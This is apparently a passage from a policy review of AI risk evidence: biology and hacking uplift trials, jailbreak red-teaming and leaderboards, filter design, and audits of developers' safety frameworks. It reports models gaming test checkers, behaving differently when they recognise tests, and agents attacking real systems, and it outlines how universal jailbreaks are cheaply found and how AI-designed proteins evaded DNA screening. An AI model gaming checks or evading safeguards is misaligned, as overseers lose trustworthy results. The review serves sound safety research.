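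Uplift trials, which compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet, work like drug trials. Researchers recruit people with roughly the skills of the attacker they are worried about and randomly assign them to the two groups. Assessors who don't know who was in which group then score the results. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any difference beyond chance comes from the model. The trials also measure what people achieve with the model, which is closer to the real danger than the model's own score. But they are slow. The laboratory trial that Active Site ran in 2025 cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR, and four new frontier models came out during its eight weeks of laboratory work.

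### The laboratory trial

The trial that surprised the forecasters is the largest of its kind. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory techniques. All of them took a four-hour course on using AI models. The researchers then randomly chose 77 to have access to the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without safety classifiers. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked.

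Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 sessions of four hours. The instructions gave the goal of each task but no method, and participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks, which model making a virus from its genetic sequence, were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that is common in gene therapy. The team had registered success on all three as the main outcome in advance.

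Five people in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three tasks, compared with four in the AI group (5.2%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small (P = 0.759; researchers usually treat a difference as statistically significant only when P is below 0.05).

The AI group did better on some smaller measures. It succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks, which included a pipetting exercise and a measurement task outside the core sequence. The largest gap was in cell culture (68.8% against 55.3%), and it fell just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, the cell culture gap was statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%). The AI group also finished cell culture about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

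After seeing how few people finished the core sequence, the team combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with an 85.5% probability that it helped at all. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could also have lowered the chance of success. Because the team chose this analysis after the fact, it is weaker evidence than the main outcome, but it draws on much more data. Together, the results are good evidence against a very large uplift from mid-2025 models and weak evidence for a small one.

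One of the trial's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers that would welcome a finding of no uplift. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. After the trial, but before learning which group each participant was in, the team lowered the pass mark for producing the virus.

### What the trial could have detected

Before the trial, Hong and colleagues expected many more people to succeed than did. They assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and calculated that about 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting that difference.

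At the actual success rate, the trial was much less sensitive. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. With 6.6% succeeding on the internet alone, doubling the odds raises the success rate to about 12%, and tripling them raises it to about 17%. So if AI had nearly doubled the share of novices who could complete the sequence, a trial of this size would have missed the effect about two times in three. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

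Repeating the trial with newer models might not settle the question. After seeing the results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of AI-assisted novices to succeed in a repeat in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If the internet group stayed near 6.6%, a trial of the same size would probably miss either difference. A standard calculation suggests that a trial would need more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as Active Site recruited, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 12%.

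### Why the models helped so little

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations. Experts write automated test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The participants may also not have used the models well. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But people who used the models more didn't do better at cell culture, so more use alone would probably not have helped.

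*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) attributes more of the lack of uplift to the models. The researchers and their colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. In the DNA-assembly task, participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, which requires no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly because the correct pieces were among the materials they requested. But many had also requested several other pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

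This changes the estimate of how hard the manual work was. The success rate was 21% if 56 people were ready to begin the work, but 41% if only 29 were. The second figure may overstate how well other novices would have done with correct advice, because the people who made the right choices may have been more able to begin with. Still, it weakens the idea that the need for manual skill is enough to protect the public from novices with a chatbot.

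Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes and handled badly written questions better. The researchers therefore expect future trials to find more uplift. They are predicting how people will perform from the models' answers, and the same kind of inference misled forecasters in 2025, so another trial is needed to confirm the prediction.

### Trials on a computer

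A second trial used models of the same generation but set tasks done at a desk. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken.

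The absolute scores were low, at about 5% without AI and 17% with it, according to *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the trial. The comparison with experts is also uneven, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Most of the problems came from automated tests that models can answer well alone, so a participant could copy the model's answer. The models alone often did better than the people using them. The trial therefore provides little independent evidence on whether the automated tests predict what people can do in a laboratory.

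| Test | Who did what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | OpenAI's o3 answered questions alone | Beat 94% of expert virologists |
| *ABC-Bench* | AI agents did biology tasks on a computer | Leading models matched or beat experts |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices solved biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Hong and colleagues | Novices worked in a laboratory | About 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task; no gain on the full sequence |

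The measured danger falls as the test gets closer to physical work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, similarly concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. A regulator who saw only the first two rows in 2025 would have been much more worried than one who saw only the last. Both sets of results are valid, but the first two rows measure what the models know and can do on a computer, while the last also depends on the user's skill.

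Developers' own trials are often too small to be informative. In a trial from Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices used either an early version of the company's Beam model or Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. One Kimi user scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's combined score, so the comparison depended heavily on one person. Reflection acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant and that nobody checked the plans in a laboratory. Comparing Beam with Kimi is a reasonable way to test whether Beam adds anything to what people can already download, but it can't show that either model is safe.

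Hacking is easier to test realistically because the real task also takes place on a computer. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial for the UK AI Security Institute in which half of the 157 participants had AI tools while they attempted challenges such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The trial included people at several skill levels, whereas Hong and colleagues studied only novices.

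### A simulated network attack

The UK institute also tests models without a human user. One test is a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. In April 2026 a model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs, and in May a newer version did so in 6 of 10.

The increase alone is weak evidence that the newer version is better, because if the two versions were equally good, ten runs of each would produce a gap at least this large in favour of the newer one nearly one time in five. But the April result was already serious, because an attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a model that succeeds every time. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 97%.

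The number of attempts a test should allow depends on who the attacker is, and developers often don't specify that. James Zhang reviewed the safety frameworks of 12 developers. The coding company Magic described a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others referred to a "well-resourced" actor without defining the term, and some didn't describe an attacker at all. Testers could reach different conclusions from the same ten runs if one has a patient criminal group in mind and another a bored student.

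The simulation also lost much of its value within weeks. Once a model completes nearly every run, the test can't measure how much more capable the next one is. A law that named this simulation as its test in April would have needed an amendment almost immediately, unlike one that left the choice of tests to a regulator. Harder simulations are also risky, since several agents attacked real systems during tests in 2026.

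### Reasons a result may be wrong

Models increasingly recognise tests, and a model that behaves differently when it does so can make the result misleading, however carefully the testers work.

A result can also depend on how the testers score cheating. A model may pass a task by exploiting the program that checks its work instead of doing the work. This affects METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long skilled people take. In an invented example, a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a skilled person eight hours. It completes four honestly, fails three, and passes three by cheating. Its success rate is 40% if the testers count cheating as failure and 70% if they count it as success, so the scoring rule determines whether the model passes the 50% threshold at eight hours.

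| How the testers treat cheating | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 4 of 10 (40%) | Under eight hours |
| As success | 7 of 10 (70%) | Over eight hours |
| Leave those tasks out | 4 of 7 (57%) | Over eight hours |

The three cases differed only in how the model's behavior was scored. METR's June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on the scoring rule, and METR did not consider them robust. No scoring rule is obviously right. Cheating doesn't show that the model can do the task, but counting it as failure ignores the chance that the model could have succeeded honestly. Finding a flaw in the checking program is also a hacking skill, which a regulator might want to know about. If a law set a threshold at eight hours, a developer that chose its own scoring rule could decide whether its model crossed it.

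Outside testers may also have too little access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The paper distinguishes three levels of access. At the lowest, testers can send requests to the model and read its answers, but know little about how the developer built it. At the middle level, they can also see some of its internal workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next word. At the highest, they can examine everything, retrain the model, and read the developer's own results.

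Limited access mostly makes testers miss dangerous abilities. If a developer leaves its filters on, testers may mistake a blocked answer for inability. If it limits the number of requests, they may not see a rare success. For example, if a model completes a task 30% of the time, a tester who has time to run it only three times will see no successes about a third of the time. Limited access occasionally causes false alarms too, because testers can't repeat a suspicious result or check how the developer got its own. The EU's code of practice requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term, so developers could offer the minimum.

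### What testers can do about it

Developers can allow for these problems by adding a safety margin and treating a model as dangerous before tests prove that it is, as several did in 2025. For an uplift trial, a developer could base its decision on the upper end of the interval instead of the central estimate. It would then treat the laboratory trial as showing a possible 2.62-fold uplift instead of a 1.42-fold one. This would also give developers a reason to pay for larger trials, since smaller trials have wider intervals and so need larger margins. However, legitimate users would face more refusals, possibly because of a danger that doesn't exist.

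METR's post, written by one of the people who ran the laboratory trial, recommends preparing safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good filters can take months to build. It also proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from product launches, to check whether the quick automated tests that developers would rely on between trials are still reliable. This schedule seems sensible for a model that a developer can restrict later, since a few months at a somewhat higher risk may be tolerable. It doesn't work for open-weight models, which developers cannot recall.

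Charnock and colleagues argue for deeper access. They accept that it has risks, such as a tester leaking trade secrets or using an unfiltered model to plan an attack, and that supervising testers takes up staff time. They think developers can probably manage these risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, and interfaces that let testers examine a model without holding a copy. Deeper access would help tests miss fewer abilities, but it wouldn't speed up trials with human participants.

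The most cautious reply is to treat every result as a lower bound on what a model can do. A success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure may mean only that the testers didn't use the right prompt or tools, or didn't allow enough time. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their trial as an estimate of the worst case.

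Tests are better at measuring what a model can do than at predicting how much harm it will cause. In 2025, laboratory uplift was lower than written test scores suggested. The laboratory trial may also overstate real danger in one respect, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. According to METR's post, researchers don't yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects.

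A developer also can't use a lower bound on a model's abilities to show that the model is safe to release. If no result can rule out danger, a threshold rule eventually requires restrictions on every capable model. Anthropic was close to that point in February 2026, when it said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. It expected that this might soon be difficult or impossible to rule out for later models.

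These studies examine how well the tests measure danger. None compared developers that had to run a test with developers that did not, so they can't show whether making tests compulsory reduces harm. The nearest evidence comes from Anthropic's own uplift trials, which contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, according to Zhang and colleagues. But Anthropic ran those trials under its own safety framework, not a legal duty.

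## Experiments on whether safeguards stop misuse

The stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 reduce harm only if they stop people who are trying to get past them. Researchers test this by acting as attackers and recording whether the model helps, how long the attack takes to develop and how much it costs. These experiments are much quicker than uplift trials because they don't need a laboratory or a group of novices.

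### How the layers work

Developers combine trained refusal, filters and later review of usage because each one sometimes fails. Refusal is part of the model, while the filters are classifiers, smaller AI programs that run alongside it. Some filters check not only requests and answers but also the model's reasoning, which users normally can't see, or signals from its internal calculations. Later review can't stop the first harmful answer, but the developer can close the account before the attacker gets many more.

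As Zhang notes, people often compare these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests. Together they let through 0.1% of harmful requests if their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% if they all miss the same ones. Real systems fall somewhere in between, because a request disguised well enough to get past the model may also get past the filter. An extra layer therefore helps most when it works differently from the others.

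### The safety margin

A filter has to separate harmless requests from harmful ones, and many requests are close to the boundary. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a safety margin, meaning that the company deliberately sets the filter to block some requests that are probably harmless. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter may then reach only harmless material.

Safeguards burden legitimate users, who vastly outnumber attackers. In a hypothetical example, a developer receives a million requests about computer security, of which 1,000 are harmful.

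| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 900 of 1,000 | 990 of 1,000 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,990 of 999,000 (1%) | 49,950 of 999,000 (5%) |

The wide margin cuts the number of harmful requests that get through from 100 to 10, but it also blocks about 444 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one it stops. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage one harmful answer can do, so developers accept wider margins for more capable models.

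Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider margin for hacking than any of its earlier models. The company sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-ins to test a company's security, code that exploits a flaw | Block, until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
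| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a margin |
| Benign | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

The public version of Fable 5 is of little use to security professionals for the work in the second row, which they do every day. To lessen this problem, Anthropic passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When it redeployed Fable 5 after the government's export controls, it added a filter that stops the one reported bypass in over 99% of cases but also blocks more routine coding and debugging. That figure doesn't show how well the filter works against new bypasses. Anthropic didn't report how many more harmless requests the filter blocks.

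Refusing borderline requests as a safety margin blocks fewer harmless questions in biology than in software security. Few people outside specialist laboratories have an innocent reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, whereas millions of programmers ask about software flaws. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, suggests that categories with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend.

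### Developers' own trials

In 2024, Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak against a prototype filter meant to block information about weapons. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours on it, and nobody found one jailbreak that worked on all ten test questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so the trial mainly showed that a strict enough filter can withstand a long attack.

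In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested a more practical version of the filters on a Claude model, using 10,000 artificially generated jailbreak attempts. Without the filters 86% succeeded, and with them 4.4% did. Refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and the computing required rose by about 24%. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version. Within a week, four of the 339 participants passed all eight stages, one with a universal jailbreak.

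*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor system that refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. These results suggest that the trade-off between safety and convenience has improved, at least for weapons. They can't be applied to Fable 5's hacking filter, which Anthropic expects to block many harmless requests.

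These trials compare the same model with and without a filter, so they give good evidence that the filter caused any difference in results. But the developer chose the questions, the attackers and the definition of success. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol, citing offline tests and testing by its own staff and outsiders. A customer can't compare that claim with Anthropic's, because the two companies used different attacks.

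### How long government experts need

AISI staff test several developers' safeguards by posing as attackers, then tell the developers what they found and help fix it. According to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, which AISI published in December 2025, they had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

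The time they needed varied enormously. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of AISI's red team, gave these examples:

| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, on other harmful topics and on biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
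| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The first comparison, in which attack time rose about 40 times, is the best-known evidence of progress. The experts used an already public attack on the weaker model but had to invent a new one for the stronger model, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. But the comparison covers only one pair of models in one of the most heavily defended areas, and Davies calls attack time a rough measure. A team also gets faster with practice, which would make a later model look weaker than it is.

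The differences come mainly from how much developers invest in safeguards. In a public competition that AISI ran with the company Gray Swan AI, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. Developers therefore can't count on safeguards improving as their models do, but they could protect a less capable model well by investing enough in its safeguards.

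In spring 2026, AISI could still bypass a leading model's safeguards within a working day. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI's red team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The Decoder described a universal jailbreak against GPT-5.5, also developed in six hours, that worked on every malicious hacking request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final version because the deployed system had a configuration problem.

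The six hours in 2026 and the seven in 2025 aren't directly comparable, because one test covered hacking and the other biology. Expert time is also becoming a less useful measure. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and once someone has built such a tool, expert time no longer limits the next attack.

Davies expects attackers and defenders to keep improving, without defenders ever winning for good. Safeguards are still useful because an attack that takes experts a day is out of reach for many amateurs, and someone who spends hours probing a model gives the developer more chances to notice.

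### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in California, tested the flagship models of four developers with the same attacks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026) collected publicly known jailbreak methods, added a few of their own, and broke them down into 67 components. Software combined the components at random into 1,000 attempts, and an experienced attacker assembled another 500 by hand.

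The researchers tested each attempt on harmful requests in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. They had 72 requests for each area. To save money, they began with eight per area and dropped any attempt that worked on fewer than half. They tested the remaining attempts on 24 new requests under the same rule, then tested those that passed on the full set. An attempt counted as a universal jailbreak if it got usable, relevant help on at least three quarters of the 72 requests in one area.

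| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attempts | Among 500 expert attempts | Cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |

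About one in 16 random attempts on Grok was a universal jailbreak, compared with 77% of the expert's attempts. Finding a universal jailbreak for hacking alone cost about $24 on Grok. The expert mostly got further by using weaknesses that random search had already exposed, so both developers would have learned of them from a cheap automated search.

Finding no jailbreak in 1,000 random attempts doesn't prove that none exists. If one attempt in 330 worked, 1,000 attempts would still all fail about 5% of the time. The table therefore gives a minimum cost for the two stronger models. The dollar amounts assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would pay.

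The scoring probably undercounted successful jailbreaks. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if three automated graders agreed that it was harmful and relevant. When people checked 600 answers, they found that the graders had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attempts. The error rates were similar for the two weaker models, so correcting for them probably wouldn't change the ranking.

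A larger uncertainty is how much the answers would help a real attacker. Timm and colleagues required specific, usable instructions but did not check whether the instructions were correct. Earlier research found that jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, although Timm and colleagues cite newer work suggesting that this effect disappears as models improve. They also scored individual answers, so their results don't show whether a developer would have noticed a real attacker in a later review and closed the account.

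A developer's position in July is a poor guide to its position a few months later. F5 (2026), a security company that sells protection for AI systems, ran a different test in August and also put Claude Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. A later edition, F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, has xAI's newer Grok 4.7 in third place, though this doesn't show that Grok 4.7 would pass FAR.AI's test.

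Improvement in one area can also hide weakness in another. The expert's attempts included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 was at least as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 in the other four areas.

### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI turned the test into its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks can reliably get usable help with weapons or hacking. Unlike most testing standards for frontier AI, it sets a minimum result. FAR.AI based that minimum on defences several developers already use, so another developer would struggle to argue that compliance is technically impossible.

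Meeting the standard doesn't make a model secure. Version 1.0 covers only attacks prepared in advance, not those that adjust to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues say these attacks, which take more resources, can be particularly effective against the best-protected models. Version 1.0 also excludes areas such as fraud and sexual imagery, and AI agents that carry out tasks by themselves.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in either set of attempts, although AISI had earlier developed one in only six hours. OpenAI's updates between the two tests may explain part of the difference. Even so, a pass would not give a regulator proof that a model is safe, because the standard's test is designed to find only the easier attacks.

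*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the project, suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models to test more thoroughly. The standard might also help in applying laws that refer to the "state of the art", such as the EU's ban on sexual imagery, because this requires knowing what competitors' safeguards can achieve. FAR.AI's version would need different requests and attacks for images. A single non-profit is also a fragile basis for a legal rule, and developers might prepare for the published attacks and neglect others.

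### What the gap between developers means for voluntary rules

The four developers operate in many of the same markets under much the same laws, yet the cost of defeating their safeguards differed by a factor of at least 240. AISI found similar gaps and attributed them to differences in effort and resources. Anthropic and OpenAI have spent more than a year building layered filters, though no law required them to reach a particular level of protection. So a voluntary system can produce strong safeguards, but it doesn't ensure that every developer has them.

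An attacker who needs only a reasonably capable model can choose the one whose safeguards cost least to defeat, so doubling the cost of defeating Fable 5's would make no difference to that person. Raising Grok 4.5's safeguards to the level of Gemini 3.1 Pro's would increase the lowest cost among the four models from $58 to $278. Raising both to the level of the other two would increase it to more than $14,000. Most of the gain therefore comes from bringing every developer up to the higher level, which is the main argument for a binding minimum.

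The argument is weaker when the best-protected model can do something that others can't. If only one model can find a certain kind of software flaw, its safeguards matter even if every other model is easy to jailbreak. Competitors usually catch up, so the safeguards may only postpone misuse, but the delay gives defenders time to repair systems and governments time to prepare. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer".

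Publicity might narrow the gap without legislation, since customers and officials can now see which models did badly. F5's later ranking is consistent with this, but xAI may have improved Grok for other reasons. A binding minimum could go out of date like any other test written into law, and if it were weak, developers might do no more than meet it.

The differences between developers matter mainly for people willing to make some effort to misuse a model. Almost all of FAR.AI's harmful requests about chemistry and explosives failed on every model when the researchers didn't use a jailbreak. FAR.AI says that someone could find the components of some successful attacks in about 15 minutes of searching.

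### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The reports on Fable 5 showed that government officials and company engineers could disagree about whether the same jailbreak was serious enough to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a severity scale for hacking jailbreaks. Its five levels run from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

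Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of use, which the draft calls "ease of weaponization": how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

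A jailbreak that gives no capability gain is rated level 0, however easy or widely known it is. Otherwise, the total gives a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the developer has no quick fix or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with another.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before anyone knew of it would score highly. The same jailbreak would be level 0 today, because ordinary scanning tools detect the flaw. Breadth and discoverability would not raise that score, since the attacker gains nothing.

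The scale is useful because, unlike a simple count of jailbreaks, it separates trivial bypasses from dangerous ones. But it measures capability gain against what other models can do, so one developer's poor safeguards can lower the score of a jailbreak on another's model. That is reasonable for judging the extra harm from a single jailbreak, but if every developer reasoned this way, each could cite the others' weaknesses as a reason not to hurry. Anthropic also benefits commercially if officials regard most jailbreaks of its models as minor, so independent assessors would make the scores more credible.

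A scale also depends on people reporting what they find. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, most developers exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Anthropic now accepts reports from anyone of Fable 5 jailbreaks that enable hacking. It doesn't require a confidentiality agreement, and it lets researchers report the same jailbreak to other developers. It doesn't pay for these reports, and AI Frontiers would like it to open a similar programme for jailbreaks related to weapons.

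### Open-weight models

Users who download a model can remove its refusals and switch off any filter that runs alongside it. In AISI's tests, experts got past the safeguards of open-weight models about as quickly as those of the least protected closed models. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, to write many of the harmful requests in their study. They also used open-weight models to rate those requests, because closed models often refused.

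Removing dangerous material from the training data is the most promising alternative, because a model can't reveal what it never learned. In October 2026 AISI reported testing this on open-weight models that design proteins. The filtering was effective and mostly spared harmless abilities, but its effects did not necessarily survive further training. An attacker with the right data and some skill might therefore restore the abilities the developer removed. It is less clear whether filtering works as well for general-purpose models, since they could reconstruct dangerous knowledge from ordinary science.

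Open-weight models also limit how long safeguards on closed models can help. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. If that gap holds, even a perfect filter on a new closed model would keep that level of hacking ability from attackers for only about half a year.

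### Repairing the screening of DNA orders

Gammack's warning that AI could disguise dangerous DNA orders from screening software has experimental support. In a 2025 *Science* paper led by Microsoft researchers, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used freely available AI design software to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 toxins and other dangerous proteins. They then checked whether four screening programs used by the industry would flag the corresponding DNA.

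The programs could not do so reliably. The researchers warned the companies that maintain the programs before publishing, and worked with them on fixes. Afterwards the programs detected, on average, about 97% of the variants most likely to still work. Because the researchers could run the same sequences through the software before and after the fix, they could attribute the improvement to it much more confidently than anyone can attribute a fall in crime to a law.

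The remaining 3% matters because, if each variant had an independent 3% chance of passing, someone who ordered ten would have about a 26% chance of getting at least one through. But the variants that didn't pass would probably alert the supplier, whereas a failed jailbreak often has no consequences for the attacker. The attacker also wouldn't know which variants worked. The researchers didn't know either, because they predicted this by computer and did not make the dangerous proteins.

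## Audits of whether developers keep to the standards

Jailbreak tests show how well a developer's safeguards work, but not whether the developer kept its other promises, such as testing a model before release, publishing the results and protecting the model from theft. Several research groups have checked this by turning the promises into a list of criteria and scoring each company against it. People often call these studies audits, although almost all of them rely on what companies choose to publish.

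### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed guide based on those commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half.

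The companies did worst on protecting their models' parameters from theft, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%. A company that scored zero may still protect its models, because the score means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of protection, and security teams have good reasons not to describe their defences. The study therefore measures only publicly visible compliance.

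The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because the main promise was to publish a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that 12 companies had published one and six, including the French developer Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, had not.

### The content of safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI then scored what the 12 published frameworks committed each company to do. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it is willing to accept. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving more credit for firm commitments than for phrases such as "may consider". One researcher initially scored most of the criteria and another scored the rest.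 Two more checked all the scores for consistency, and the team published its reasons for each of the 780 scores.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The table compares the median company with a hypothetical one that follows the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median company | Best practices combined |
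|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap between the columns suggests that most companies could commit to much more without developing new practices. The gap is largest for governance, probably because other industries worked out long ago how to run a risk committee or an internal audit. Seven of the 12 frameworks had nothing on internal audit. No company committed to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Companies scored best on explaining how they decide whether to release a model, with ten of the 12 scoring at least 50%.

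These percentages don't measure safety. Stelling and colleagues chose a deliberately ambitious benchmark and their own weights, and they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company could therefore score well by setting a precise threshold too high for any dangerous model to reach.

The vague wording is a bigger obstacle to enforcing the frameworks than the low scores. If a company says it "may" pause development when a test goes badly, no one can later show that it broke its word. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are currently more useful for improving companies' own practices than for holding companies to account.

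### How far raters agree

Raters mostly agree on which companies rank highest but agree less on the rest. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 21%, while AI Lab Watch, a website that rates AI developers, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of outside experts grades AI companies. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and five others, including Meta and xAI, got grades in the D range. The index covers six areas of company conduct, so the grades reflect more than the companies' safety frameworks.

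Much of the disagreement comes from what each rater counts. Meta's framework describes specific scenarios in which its models could cause a catastrophe, while Google DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks, so Meta came out slightly ahead. Raters who also counted published safety research and reports on individual models ranked Meta well behind Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind could overtake Meta on the framework-only score by rewording a few sentences, without changing what its staff do.

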